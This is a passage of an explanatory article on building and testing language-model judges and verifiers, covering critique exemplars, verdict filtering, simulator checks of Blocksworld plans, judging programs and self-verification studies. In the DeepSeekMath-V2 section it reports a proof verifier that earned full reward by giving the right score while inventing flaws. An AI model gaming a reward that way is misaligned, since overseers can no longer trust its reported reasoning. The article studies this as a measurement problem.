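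The critiques have to be detailed enough for a new employee to follow. One example comes from Honeycomb, a company whose software turns plain-English requests into database queries. A user asked for the slowest trace (the record of one request passing through a system). The critique is that the query finds the longest duration but does not group the results by trace, so it cannot show which trace was slowest. Husain finds that most faulty judge prompts have critiques that are missing or too short, or examples with too little variety.

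At Honeycomb, the judge agreed with the expert more than 90% of the time after three rounds of revision. About half of the queries were bad, so agreement was a reasonable measure. Husain recommends measuring precision and recall separately when failures are rare. Small samples also make the agreement rate uncertain, since agreement on 27 of 30 cases, for example, is compatible with a true rate from about 73% to 98%.

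The expert's standards may also shift towards the judge's. The Honeycomb expert saw the model's critiques while writing his own, and he realized from them that he had been inconsistent about some borderline cases. This probably improved his standards, but part of the increase in agreement may have come from changes in his own judgments. A fairer test would have the expert judge new cases without seeing the model's verdicts.

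Husain usually revises prompts by hand and reports little luck with optimizers such as DSPy, though he gives no measurements.

### Judging programs

In all of these methods, a language model still has to read every answer. Two groups in 2026 instead had a model write programs to judge the answers.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, begin with a set of outputs labeled correct or wrong. A model writes up to three small sets of Python checks, and a search improves them over 20 steps. Each step takes the most promising set and gives a model examples of outputs that it misjudged. The model diagnoses which loopholes let wrong outputs through and which rules reject correct ones. A second call uses this diagnosis to write up to three revised sets, which join the candidates. The search ranks the candidates by this formula:

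F1 + α√(log(1 + *T*) / (1 + *t*)) − β*m* + γ*f*

Here *T* is the number of selections so far, *t* is how often the search has selected this set, and *m* is the number of checks in it. The last term, *f*, is 1 if the set accepts more than half of the correct outputs and rejects more than half of the wrong ones, and 0 otherwise. The square root favors sets that the search has rarely tried, and β penalizes long ones. The researchers tune the three weights for each task. The search returns the set with the highest F1, or the smallest of these if there is a tie.

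The finished sets contained one to six checks. The largest improvement was on a test of whether models call software functions correctly, where the F1 of the checks written by GPT-5.4 rose from 30.1 to 85.1. The 85.1 is probably too high because the search chose the checks using the same labeled outputs. On another model's outputs, those checks scored only 49.7, no better than the first draft did on those outputs. Other checks transferred well. A set that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for a test of following instructions scored 81.5 on the original outputs and 79.5 on the new ones.

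In these judges, a language model first extracts the values that the code checks, such as the final answer or a list of equations. If it extracts the wrong value, the code will check the wrong thing.

Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, use programs to decide which of two replies is better. The human input is ten rubrics that code can express, such as logical coherence, and 500 labeled pairs of replies from each dataset. Claude Opus 4.6 writes 80 programs that each score a reply. One measures coherence partly by how much the vocabulary shifts between parts of a reply. Each program votes for the reply with the higher score, or abstains if the difference is below a threshold. The researchers use the labeled pairs to set the thresholds and select the best programs, usually fewer than 20. A statistical model weights the votes by estimating each program's accuracy from how often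 it agrees with the others. If the result is close, the system can pass the pair to a language model.

Across five datasets, the programs alone picked the preferred reply 78.1% of the time, matching a 13-billion-parameter language model while judging 47 times as many pairs per second. GPT-5 with reasoning reached 85.7%. Passing the uncertain pairs to a seven-billion-parameter model raised the programs' accuracy to 82.2% and was about twice as fast as using that model for every pair.

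Programs can be biased too. Adding lists, emojis and similar formatting to a reply changed 23% of the programs' verdicts, more than for any of nine language models. Huang and colleagues had a coding agent remove the lines that rewarded such formatting, which lowered the figure to 14%, although the formatted replies then won slightly more often. Swapping the order of two equally good replies never changed the programs' vote, but it changed 40% to 94% of the language models' verdicts.

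Features like vocabulary and length can help predict which reply people will prefer, but they cannot show whether a plan works. A program has to simulate the plan's actions to check that, as VAL already does.

### Choosing a method

The Blocksworld procedure and BootstrapFewShot are good starting points for a developer who has a validator. If a program can also generate the reasoning, as it can for Blocksworld, the program's critiques will be more reliable than a model's. Showing the model the answer makes most sense when there is an answer key and the critiques the model writes without it reach the right verdicts for bad reasons.

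When quality is a matter of judgment, expert critiques are the natural choice. An expert's verdicts can also replace the validator's in a verdict filter. The expert could write five critiques and mark another hundred cases only as pass or fail, and the model would draft critiques for those hundred. The expert should then read the few drafts that go into the prompt, since a critique can reach the correct verdict through bad reasoning.

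If only labels are available, the choice of method depends on how many there are. DSPy recommends BootstrapFewShot for about ten examples and the search over several prompts for 50 or more. Refining guidelines took 100 labels per type of claim, and the programs that compared replies used 500 per dataset. Judging programs are most attractive when there are many outputs to judge and the relevant features are easy to extract. With only ten labels, a developer can build a judge but can hardly test it, because each case changes the measured accuracy by ten percentage points. Labeling another 50 outputs would probably help more than switching methods.

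## What does agreement with the validator show about an example?

If a critique's verdict matches VAL's and VAL is right, the verdict is right, but the reasoning before it may still contain false statements. These matter in an exemplar because the model imitates the whole critique, not just the verdict on the last line.

Call a critique sound if each of its checks is correct and the checks support the verdict. A sound critique always reaches the right verdict, so the filter keeps all the sound ones. An unsound critique can also get through, either by luck or because its mistakes happen not to affect the outcome. Let *s* be the share of critiques that are sound before filtering, and *a* the chance that an unsound critique matches the validator. The filter keeps all of *s* and a fraction *a* of the rest, so the sound share of the survivors is:

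*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*a*)

In the earlier case of 60 sound answers and 40 guesses between two verdicts, *s* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, so filtering would leave a pool that is only 75% sound. Eight exemplars drawn from this pool would include two unsound ones on average, and the chance that all eight are sound is about 10%.

| Sound before filtering | Chance that an unsound critique matches | Critiques kept | Sound after filtering |
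|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 64% | 94% |
| 60% | 50% | 80% | 75% |
| 60% | 90% | 96% | 63% |
| 20% | 75% | 80% | 25% |

A developer sees only how many critiques the filter kept. If it kept 80%, three-quarters of the pool could be sound, or only one-quarter, and the developer couldn't tell which from the verdicts.

The value of *a* depends on how readily the verifier accepts plans. A verifier that accepts nearly every plan will match VAL on nearly every correct plan, even if it checks nothing. Matches on wrong plans rule out that behavior, but they don't show that the verifier found a real error, since one mistaken objection is enough to produce the verdict "the plan is wrong."

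### An error that the filter would keep

One critique that Bohnet and colleagues print, from the first round of the sample run described earlier, has this kind of flaw. Its verdict is that the plan is wrong because the ninth action, picking up b2, is impossible. Tracing b2 through the plan confirms that verdict but not all of the critique's reasoning.

| Action | Where b2 is afterwards | What is on b2 afterwards |
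|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstack b5 from b2 | On b1 | Nothing |
| 2. Put down b5 | On b1 | Nothing |
| 3. Unstack b2 from b1 | In the hand | Nothing |
| 4. Put down b2 | On the table | Nothing |
| 5. Pick up b3 | On the table | Nothing |
| 6. Stack b3 on b2 | On the table | b3 |
| 7. Pick up b5 | On the table | b3 |
| 8. Stack b5 on b3 | On the table | b3, with b5 on top |
| 9. Pick up b2 | Impossible | |

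The only false precondition for picking up b2 is that b2 is clear. The critique marks this as false because b3 is on b2, but it gives the same reason for marking as false that b2 is on the table. Having b3 on top of b2 has no bearing on whether b2 is on the table. The critique's own entry for step four puts b2 there, and no later action moves it.

VAL would reject this plan, so a verdict filter would keep the critique. Used as an exemplar, the critique would suggest that a block is no longer on the table once another block sits on it. The mistake is harmless here because the hand could not pick up a covered block anyway, but it could cause the verifier to wrongly reject a plan that later uncovers the block and picks it up.

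Bohnet and colleagues print three more critiques from this run, and two of them also contain errors. In the second round, the model writes out the whole state after each action but drops the fact that b2 is on the table after stacking b3 on b2. In the last critique, the model accepts an eight-action plan. From step six onwards, it lists b3 as both clear and not clear and omits that b2 is on b5, yet its conclusion includes b2 on b5 in the final state. That fact is true and is part of the goal, but the model may have copied it from the goal without checking. A verifier that did this would also accept plans that miss the goal.

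All four critiques reach the right verdict on the plan they walk through, and three of them are unsound by the definition above. Four critiques of one problem are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that an unsound critique can reach the right verdict.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons elsewhere

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the same problem in newer models, using mathematical proofs. For *AdvancedMathBench*, they collected 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level and had experts mark the errors. Eleven models then judged the proofs and explained their verdicts. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but its score fell to 55.1% when the scoring also took account of its reasons. The average drop across all eleven models was 12.3 percentage points.

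These drops do not measure how often the reasons were wrong, because the scoring allows partial credit. A rejection earned full credit if it identified all the relevant errors, 0.75 if it found the main one but missed others, and 0.5 if its reasons matched the experts' poorly. GPT-5.5's correct rejections earned about 0.75 on average. Nearly all of them may have earned 0.75, or half may have earned full credit and half 0.5. Accepting a valid proof earned full credit whatever the model wrote, so a correct acceptance with bad reasoning scored the same as one with good reasoning.

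Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, studied judges that choose the better of two replies. They split human experts' reasons into separate points and counted how many of these a judge also made. The best of 19 models matched only about 40%. In one case, a user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the same reply as the experts but gave none of their four reasons. It praised the emoji and the heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length. The larger o3 chose the same reply and gave three of the four reasons, including the broken length limit.

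A low match is weaker evidence of bad reasoning here than in Blocksworld, because people can prefer a reply for several good reasons. The researchers' training experiment is more relevant to the verdict filter. When they rewarded a judge only for choosing the right reply, the share of its reasons that matched fell from 25% to 21%. When the reward also depended on the reasons, the share rose to 37%. Verdict accuracy during training was almost the same both times, so a developer watching only the verdicts would have missed the difference.

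A single round of bootstrapping should not cause such a decline, because it involves no training. The risk is greater if examples that pass the validator in early rounds go into the prompt for later rounds.

### Which plans survive

Verdict filtering can also change the mix of plans in the pool. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, had GPT-4 write and judge plans for 100 Blocksworld problems, with no examples in the verifier prompt. Each run ended when the verifier accepted a plan or after 15 rounds. The researchers then checked the final plans with VAL. The last row of this table adds what a verdict filter would have kept.

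| | Valid plans | Invalid plans |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 55 | 45 |
| GPT-4 accepted | 54 | 38 |
| GPT-4 rejected | 1 | 7 |
| Kept by a verdict filter | 54 | 7 |

Valid plans make up 55% of all plans but 89% of those that pass the filter. Eight exemplars drawn at random from the filtered set would therefore include about seven acceptances, and the video experiments described earlier suggest that such a set could make a lenient judge more lenient. The filter also removes the 38 invalid plans whose errors GPT-4 missed, which are the cases where an example of a correct critique would be most useful.

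These figures exaggerate how lenient GPT-4 was, because a run ended as soon as the verifier accepted a plan. The runs averaged 3.48 rounds, so they produced about 348 plans in total. GPT-4 rejected about 248 of these before the final round, and the table omits them. If all the omitted plans were invalid, GPT-4 accepted 38 of 293 invalid plans, or 13%, and a filter applied to every round would have kept far more rejections than acceptances.

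The size of the skew depends on the gap between the two error rates. Filtering multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong plans by this factor:

(1 − false rejection rate) / (1 − false acceptance rate)

For the final plans above, the factor is 6.3. In the test by Stechly and colleagues, where GPT-4 judged a fixed set of 500 plans, the two error rates were similar and the factor is 1.04. A filter would have kept 131 correct and 281 wrong plans in that test, almost the same mix as before filtering. The skew should therefore be measured for each batch by counting the critiques of correct and wrong plans before and after filtering.

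#### Balancing the pool

A developer can correct the proportions by setting quotas, such as four valid plans and four invalid ones, and generating critiques until both are filled. At GPT-4's rates on the final plans, getting four valid examples would take four or five valid plans. Getting four invalid examples would take about 26 invalid plans on average, because only 7 in 45 critiques of them would pass. To be 95% sure of getting four, the developer would need 48 invalid plans, which is still a small number when a program can generate thousands of problems.

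Even with quotas, the four surviving critiques of wrong plans would come from plans that the model rejected, either because it could already find their errors or by luck. The harder cases, wrong plans that the model accepted, would still be missing. To cover them, a person could critique one of these plans, or the model could do so using VAL's error report.

Kong and colleagues found the opposite imbalance when they trained a verifier for proofs. Adding difficult, expert-checked proofs, most of them invalid, to the training data raised the share of invalid proofs it rejected from 72.1% to 79.8%, but lowered the share of valid proofs it accepted from 66.1% to 56.8%. The researchers then had models repair flawed proofs by following the experts' corrections, and added about 1,200 repaired proofs to the training data. Acceptance of valid proofs rose to 81.4%, while rejection of invalid ones fell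 to 77.0%. The test set had only 94 proofs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the changes are large and in the expected direction.

### Checking each step with a simulator

In Blocksworld, a stronger filter needs only a short program. The critiques print their facts in PDDL notation, such as `(ontable b2)`, so code can extract them and compare them with a simulation of the plan. A full check would work as follows:

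1. Run the plan in the simulator and save the state before and after each action.
2. Compare every precondition that the critique marks "true" or "false" with the saved state.
3. Compare every fact in the critique's resulting states with the saved ones.
4. Look for missing facts. If the critique writes out the whole state, every true fact should appear. If it lists only changes, every effect of the action should appear.
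5. If the plan runs to the end, compare the goal facts in the conclusion with the final state.

The four printed critiques show what each level of strictness would achieve. Each row of the table below adds a comparison to those in the rows above it.

| Comparison added | Critiques kept, out of four |
|---|---|
| Verdict | 4 |
| First impossible step | 4 |
| Truth of each precondition | 3 |
| Truth of each fact in the resulting states | 2 |
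| Missing facts | 1 |

Requiring the example to identify the right step would not have caught the mistake about b2, because step nine really is impossible. Catching it requires comparing individual preconditions. That comparison would still miss the contradictory entries for b3, since they never affected a precondition.

The extra comparisons reduce *a* in the formula. If only 5% of unsound critiques passed, a pool that began 60% sound would end 97% sound. The pool would also be smaller, and would probably favor short plans even more than verdict filtering does. The training set is large enough for a developer to discard three in four critiques and set a separate quota for long plans.

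Some errors are worse than others. A critique that omits an irrelevant fact might still make a useful exemplar, and if few critiques pass the validator, a developer could accept omissions before false preconditions. For eight exemplars, though, it seems simpler to keep only critiques with no errors.

### Planting known errors

If no simulator can read the reasoning, a developer can start with a correct answer and insert a known error. The filter then keeps only critiques that identify that error.

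*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) uses this idea to test judges that compare a correct answer with a flawed one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads each judge's reasons alongside a note of the planted error. The reasons count as correct only if they point out that specific error. A general remark that one answer is more accurate doesn't count, nor does pointing out a different flaw.

The developer could alter a plan by deleting an action, swapping two actions or changing a block's name. VAL should then check the altered plan, because some changes, such as swapping two independent moves, can leave it valid. VAL also reports where the plan fails, which may be later than the altered step. The critique should name the failure that VAL reports.

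Planting errors produces as many wrong plans as the developer wants, so it also helps balance the pool. But planted errors may differ from the ones a model makes by itself. A deleted action often causes an obvious failure at the next step, whereas a model's own plan may fail because of a mistake about a block's position several moves earlier. The pool should therefore include some of the model's own wrong plans.

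### GenPRM

In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied step-level filtering to mathematics, where no simulator can check every sentence of a solution. They were training a process reward model, a verifier that judges each step as well as the final answer. They used 7,500 training problems with known answers and built the critiques in three stages.

In the first stage, the researchers labeled the steps without reading them. They had a model continue the solution from each point 32 to 128 times and recorded how often it reached the known answer. They labeled a step correct if the success rate after it was at least 80% of the rate before it. For example, if half of the continuations from before a step succeeded but only a fifth of those from after it did, the ratio would be 0.4 and they would label the step "wrong".

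In the second stage, a larger model, QwQ-32B, analyzed each step in words and wrote Python code to check it. The system ran the code, and the model received the output before continuing. In one published example, from a trained GenPRM verifier, the written analysis approved a step that had replaced cos 86° with sin 2° instead of sin 4°. The code compared the two values and printed "False", which prompted the model to reconsider.

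In the third stage, the researchers used QwQ-32B to filter the solutions. It identified the first wrong step in each solution, if there was one, and they kept the solution only if every step label matched the label from the first stage. They discarded about 51% of the data and trained on the remaining 23,000 examples.

This consensus filter is harder to pass by luck than a verdict filter. An eight-step solution has nine possible outcomes, since the first error can be at any step or nowhere. If an unsound critique were equally likely to give any of the nine, a pool that began 60% sound would end 93% sound, compared with 75% if it were equally likely to give either of two verdicts. In practice, the outcomes would not be equally likely. The labels are also estimates, and a wrong step may look correct if a model can recover from it and still reach the known answer.

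The researchers tested their verifiers on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a mathematical solution. Its F1 score combines accuracy on solutions with errors and those without. A seven-billion-parameter model scored 60.0 when trained only on the step labels and 75.2 when also trained on the reasoning and code. Taking the majority vote of eight critiques raised the second score to 80.5, above the 78.3 of an earlier verifier ten times as large.

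Most of the gain came from the written reasoning. With eight votes, a model trained on the reasoning alone scored 78.8, and one trained on the code alone scored 69.6 when it could run the code. Training on both and running the code raised the score to 80.5. These comparisons do not measure how much the consensus filter contributed.

### Using another model to check the critiques

When neither a simulator nor code can check the reasoning, a second model can read each critique. The checking prompt in *ScalePRM* (2025) lists a correct label with an incorrect or incomplete explanation as an error.

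In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a proof verifier with rewards for matching the experts' scores. It could earn the full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaws. They therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the claimed flaws exist and justify the score, and they multiplied the original reward by its rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. The same meta-verifier provided both the reward and these ratings, so part of the increase may reflect analyses that suit this particular checker. Similarly, *CAPE* (2025) reports that checking each claimed issue separately reduced the share of cases with invented issues from 19% to 4%.

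Shao and colleagues think it is easier for a model to review a claimed flaw than to find one. A checking model is therefore most useful for rejections, where it has a specific flaw to check. Confirming an acceptance means confirming that the answer has no flaws, which takes as much work as judging the answer again.

A developer should test the checking model before relying on it. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a suitable test, in which a model writes correct answers with deliberately wrong explanations and an evaluator has to detect the wrong explanations. For plans, the developer could take sound critiques, change one precondition in each from "true" to "false", leave the verdict unchanged, and count how many of the altered critiques the checker catches.

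People reading the critiques also need to be careful, because fluent reasoning can support a wrong conclusion. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), human annotators read the explanations judges gave for wrong verdicts. They could infer the judge's verdict from 87% of the explanations, and the correct verdict from only 2%. Reviewers of the final eight exemplars should therefore compare each line with the problem and the plan, since checking only whether the argument is coherent would miss most errors.

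### Does the reasoning produce the verdict?

A critique can match a simulator in every comparison and still not show how the model reached its verdict. The model might have produced an answer early and then written checks to support it.

Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, examined this possibility in small models that write an explanation followed by a claim that a program can check. They compared ordinary training with training that had an extra objective, in which a simple classifier had to predict the program's label from the model's hidden states (its internal activations while processing the explanation).

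In an artificial task, both versions learned to make the correct claim every time. When the researchers then replaced the hidden states of one explanation with those of another, the claim changed to match in 73% to 89% of cases after training with the extra objective, but in only 31% after ordinary training. So the ordinarily trained models got the claims right largely without using the explanations.

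Linking the explanation to the program's label did not make the text accurate. In a test on computer code, the labels could be read from the hidden states 98.6% of the time, but the explanations often described some other program. Given a sorting function, the model correctly labeled its running time as quadratic (growing with the square of the list's length), but the explanation was "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass", with linear running time. In a controlled repeat of the test, explanations gave the correct running time about 18% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three options.

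The code result is partly due to the experiment's design, because the training data deliberately paired programs with explanations of other programs. The models were also tiny by current standards, with at most 124 million parameters in this test. The experiments show that correct claims, informative hidden states and accurate explanations can occur without one another, but not how often this happens in a large model that checks a plan step by step. Such a model's final verdict may depend heavily on the states it has written down.

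For an exemplar, the accuracy of the text matters more than how it was produced, since the next model sees only the text. How the text is produced matters more in the finished verifier, especially if people use its critiques to decide how to repair a plan. A developer can test this without access to the model's hidden states by stopping a critique partway, changing one fact in the latest state it wrote down so that a later action becomes impossible, and letting the model continue. If the verdict usually changes to "the plan is wrong", the model is relying on the written state. If the verdict usually stays the same, the model may be going back to the original problem or ignoring its own checks, and the rest of the critique should show which.

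## Do bootstrapped examples make a better verifier?

The bootstrapped exemplars made almost no difference in the most direct test so far. Bohnet and colleagues ran their loop on 1,000 Blocksworld validation problems with Gemini 1.5 Pro, once with the eight exemplars in the verifier prompt and once with none. The final plan was correct for 79.7% of problems when the prompt included the exemplars and 79.5% when it didn't, a difference of two problems.

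The two runs belong to an ablation, a set of runs that remove parts of a system to find out what each contributes. Starting with the third row of this table, each verifier prompt has one fewer part than the prompt above it.

| Verifier prompt | First plans correct | Final plans correct | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight exemplars, five votes per plan | 57.1% | 84.6% | 14.0 |
| Eight exemplars, two votes per plan | 56.1% | 84.5% | 12.2 |
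| Eight exemplars | 56.2% | 79.7% | 6.3 |
| No exemplars | 55.7% | 79.5% | 6.1 |
| Also no domain definition | 56.0% | 74.4% | 5.8 |
| Also no numbered checks | 55.2% | 64.0% | 4.1 |
| Also no instruction to verify each action | 56.1% | 57.5% | 3.4 |

Removing the rules and instructions lowered the score by 22 points, apparently because the verifier accepted plans sooner, including many wrong ones. At two calls per round, the figures in the last column mean that the average run fell from about three rounds to 1.7.

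Voting added nearly five points, but both voting runs also used exemplars, so the ablation can't show whether voting needs them. The paper's headline result has the same problem because it combines eight exemplars with five votes. On 600 easier problems with three to five blocks, the loop raised accuracy from 49.8% to 89.3% with that combination, and to 85.5% without the votes.

The exemplars did have room to improve results. When VAL supplied the verdicts instead of the model, the loop solved 92.7% of problems with three to seven blocks, 13 points more than with the zero-shot verifier. Logistics left much less room, since the loop solved 93.2% of problems with the zero-shot verifier and only 95.0% with VAL. Bohnet and colleagues used zero-shot verifier prompts for most of their tasks because these need no bootstrapping and are easier to apply to a new task.

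### Limits of the test

A difference of two problems in 1,000 is well within chance. The planning prompt was the same in every row of the table and the temperature was zero, yet the share of correct first plans ranged from 55.2% to 57.1%. The run with exemplars happened to start half a point ahead, so it improved on its first plans slightly less than the run without exemplars did.

If we treat the two runs as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the exemplars goes from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 3.7. A test of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about five points. The exemplars could therefore help or hurt by two or three points, and this test would probably miss it.

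Both runs used the same problems, so a paired comparison, which counts the problems that only one run solved, could have been more sensitive. If there were 100 such problems, the detectable effect would shrink from five points to just under three. But Bohnet and colleagues report only totals, so we can't tell how many there were.

#### Final plans and verdicts

The test also measures the verifier indirectly, because it scores the plans that come out of the loop. Suppose each new plan has the same chance *p* of being correct, and the loop continues until the verifier accepts one. With a false acceptance rate *α* and a false rejection rate *β*, the share of accepted plans that are correct is:

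*p*(1 − *β*) / (*p*(1 − *β*) + (1 − *p*)*α*)

Very different verifiers can return correct plans at the same rate. When *p* = 50%, a verifier that accepts every correct plan and 10% of wrong ones returns a correct plan 91% of the time. So does a verifier that accepts only half of the correct plans and 5% of the wrong ones. The second takes twice as many rounds, an average of 3.6 instead of 1.8, and would be much worse at screening a fixed set of plans.

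The runs with and without exemplars took nearly the same number of calls and reached nearly the same accuracy. In this simple model, that is only possible if both error rates were also similar. The inference is rough because real problems differ in difficulty, but it makes it less likely that the exemplars changed strictness by a large amount without this showing in the final scores.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to define verifier gain as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. In the earlier example of 100 plans, the verifier has a gain of 41 points, because 81% of the plans it accepted were correct, compared with 40% of all the plans. The researchers compared the predicted gain with the results of real loops for 144 pairs of models, and the two matched more closely as the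 limit on attempts rose from three to ten. A developer can therefore use one round of verdicts to estimate what a verifier prompt would add, without running the loop.

#### The missing comparisons

Comparing eight exemplars with none can't show which part of the bootstrapping matters. That would take several more runs.

| Comparison | What the difference would measure |
|---|---|
| No exemplars and the seed alone | The value of the handwritten critique |
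| The seed alone and eight filtered critiques | The value of generating more |
| Eight filtered and eight unfiltered critiques | The value of the verdict filter |
| Eight critiques with their own verdicts and with reversed ones | Whether the verifier learns from the judgments or only from their form |

The third comparison would probably show little difference in Blocksworld. If 89% of critiques reach the right verdict, as in the earlier example, eight unfiltered critiques contain about one wrong verdict on average. The filter would then replace a single exemplar, and detecting the effect could take many thousands of problems. The filter should matter more on tasks where the model often reaches the wrong verdict.

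Adding the exemplars to the weaker prompts would also be useful. Eight worked critiques show a model how to check each action even if the prompt has no instruction to do it, so they might have recovered much of what the 57.5% prompt lost. In that case exemplars and instructions would be substitutes, and the null result would mean only that one of them is enough.

### The dispute over self-verification

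Researchers also disagree about whether a model can usefully judge its own answers. Stechly and colleagues found that self-critique made results worse in most of their tests, and they recommend sound external validators. They had GPT-4 answer a problem, judge its answer and try again, for up to 15 rounds. They used 100 problems from each of four tasks: Game of 24, graph coloring, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. In Game of 24, the model combines four given numbers into an expression that equals 24. In graph coloring, it assigns a color to every point in a network so that no two linked points share a color.

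| Task | First answer | GPT-4 judges | GPT-4 judges step by step | Validator judges and names the first error | Validator judges 15 separate tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 32% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 0% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 53% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 5% | 8% | 9% |

In the last column, GPT-4 answered the same question up to 15 times with no feedback, and the validator picked out a correct answer if there was one. This did about as well as detailed feedback on every task except Blocksworld and, to a lesser extent, Game of 24. Much of the benefit of these loops therefore came from making many attempts and reliably recognizing a correct one.

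Self-critique did the clearest harm in graph coloring, where GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings. A typical critique named two points of the same color and wrongly stated that they were linked. This kind of mistake appeared in the critiques of 72 out of 100 correct colorings. The other two declines are weak evidence of harm, since accuracy fell by only two problems out of 100 in Game of 24 and by four in Mystery Blocksworld. Self-critique helped in ordinary Blocksworld.

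The column for step-by-step judging comes from the paper's appendix, and its results weaken the case against self-verification. In Game of 24, asking GPT-4 to reason before its verdict cut false acceptances from 320 to 6 out of 3,071 and false rejections from 213 to 44 out of 1,029. The loop then solved 32% of problems, close to the 38% it solved with a validator. The longer critiques used 17 times as many output tokens and more than doubled the cost of verification. In Blocksworld, false acceptances fell from 64 to 26, but false rejections rose from 24 to 37 and the loop did no better.

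#### Prompt, format and model

Bohnet and colleagues report much larger gains, but they changed several things at once. Their verifier prompt had numbered checks, their problems were in PDDL rather than the English used by Stechly and colleagues, their planning prompt had 16 solved problems instead of one, and their models were newer. To separate some of these factors, they ran the prompt templates of Stechly and colleagues on Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one solved problem in the planning prompt.

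| Problem format | Verifier reasons step by step | First plans correct | Final plans correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | No | 18.5% | 19.2% |
| English | Yes | 20.3% | 29.7% |
| PDDL | No | 40.3% | 47.3% |
| PDDL | Yes | 39.2% | 65.0% |

Across the four rows, the same model gains between less than one point and 26 points from self-critique. In English and without step-by-step reasoning, the newer model improved its plans no more than expected from the pessimistic results. PDDL and explicit reasoning each helped, and combining them helped more than the sum of their separate effects. One plausible reason is that PDDL lists the facts in a form that the model can copy and update at each step.

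The improvement also depends on the model. With the zero-shot verifier prompt, GPT-4o rose from 42.8% to 64.2% on the easier Blocksworld problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68.0% to 89.5%. Gemma 2, a smaller 27-billion-parameter model, did not improve on Blocksworld and improved only modestly on Logistics.

Both groups found that self-critique helps on ordinary Blocksworld, but they differ on how much. Their results conflict directly only on Mystery Blocksworld, where Bohnet and colleagues report a rise from 22.3% to 35.2% without voting. Bohnet and colleagues did not test Game of 24 or graph coloring, so their results can't refute the finding that GPT-4 rejects nearly all correct colorings. Both sets of results also support using a validator where one exists. VAL's verdicts did better than the model's own in every comparison except Mystery Blocksworld with voting, where the difference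 was half a point and well within chance.

The planning prompt may also have inflated the gains. It allowed only the plan, with no additional text, so the model could not write out the states until the critique. A separate check would help less if the model worked through the states before answering.

### Newer models

Models from 2025 onwards can judge short plans almost without error. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had two models label plans from a standard planning benchmark as valid or invalid. GPT-4o was right 80.4% of the time, and GPT-5, at its low reasoning setting, was right 99.6% of the time. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-4o rejected about 32% of valid plans and accepted about 3% of invalid ones. For GPT-5, both rates were around 0.5% or lower.

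An error rate this low leaves exemplars almost nothing to improve on this kind of problem. It also counts against using formal tools here. The researchers had GPT-5 translate each plan into a formal model and ran a model checker, a program that tests whether the model meets its specification. This method was right 95.9% of the time, and 7% of the translations were unusable. GPT-5's direct verdicts were more accurate because the translation introduced errors.

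But the plans in this test came from a dataset, and models may find it harder to judge their own work. Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. The models judged their own answers, answers from the same model family and answers from other families. Self-verification gave the smallest gains. Models that solved more problems tended to accept more of their own wrong answers, though they were slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

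A model that makes a mistake while solving a problem may make it again while checking, which would explain the pattern. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models gain little partly because they have already checked their work, which leaves fewer errors for a second check to find. They searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

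This result suggests comparing bootstrapped exemplars with the equally simple option of using a different model family as the verifier, which is also inexpensive. The largest model in the experiments had 72 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for today's leading models, but a developer can easily test it by running the same prompt on two models.

Critics can also fail when they judge single actions. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested a critic that was a second copy of the acting model and reviewed each action before the agent took it. Taking an impossible action ended the attempt. On 40 solvable tasks, the critic improved none of the four models, and GPT-4o's success rate fell from 40% to 35%. Impossible actions ended about two-thirds of attempts with or without a critic, while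 the share of attempts that ran out of steps rose from 0.6% to 15% with the critic because each rejection used up a step.

These were older models without built-in reasoning. The critic saw the same history as the agent and had no way to look up the current state. Bohnet and colleagues' prompt requires the verifier to reconstruct the state after every action. The negative result is a reason to doubt critics that have neither new information nor a procedure, but it is weaker evidence against a verifier with the numbered checks.

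### What exemplars teach

An exemplar can show a model the required format, suggest how often each verdict should occur, and demonstrate a way of reasoning. The null result in Blocksworld makes sense if the instructions in the verifier prompt already supplied most of this. The zero-shot critiques that Bohnet and colleagues print do follow the required structure, so the model had little left to learn about format from exemplars. In the problem-solving experiments mentioned earlier, format was also the main thing that recent strong models learned from exemplars.

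Solved examples did help the same model write plans. In Blocksworld, accuracy rose with the number of examples in the planning prompt, leveled off from about eight and peaked around 16. The planning prompt gives the rules but no procedure for finding a solution, so the examples may show the model something the instructions leave out. By contrast, checking a plan has a known procedure that fits in three lines.

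#### Verdicts

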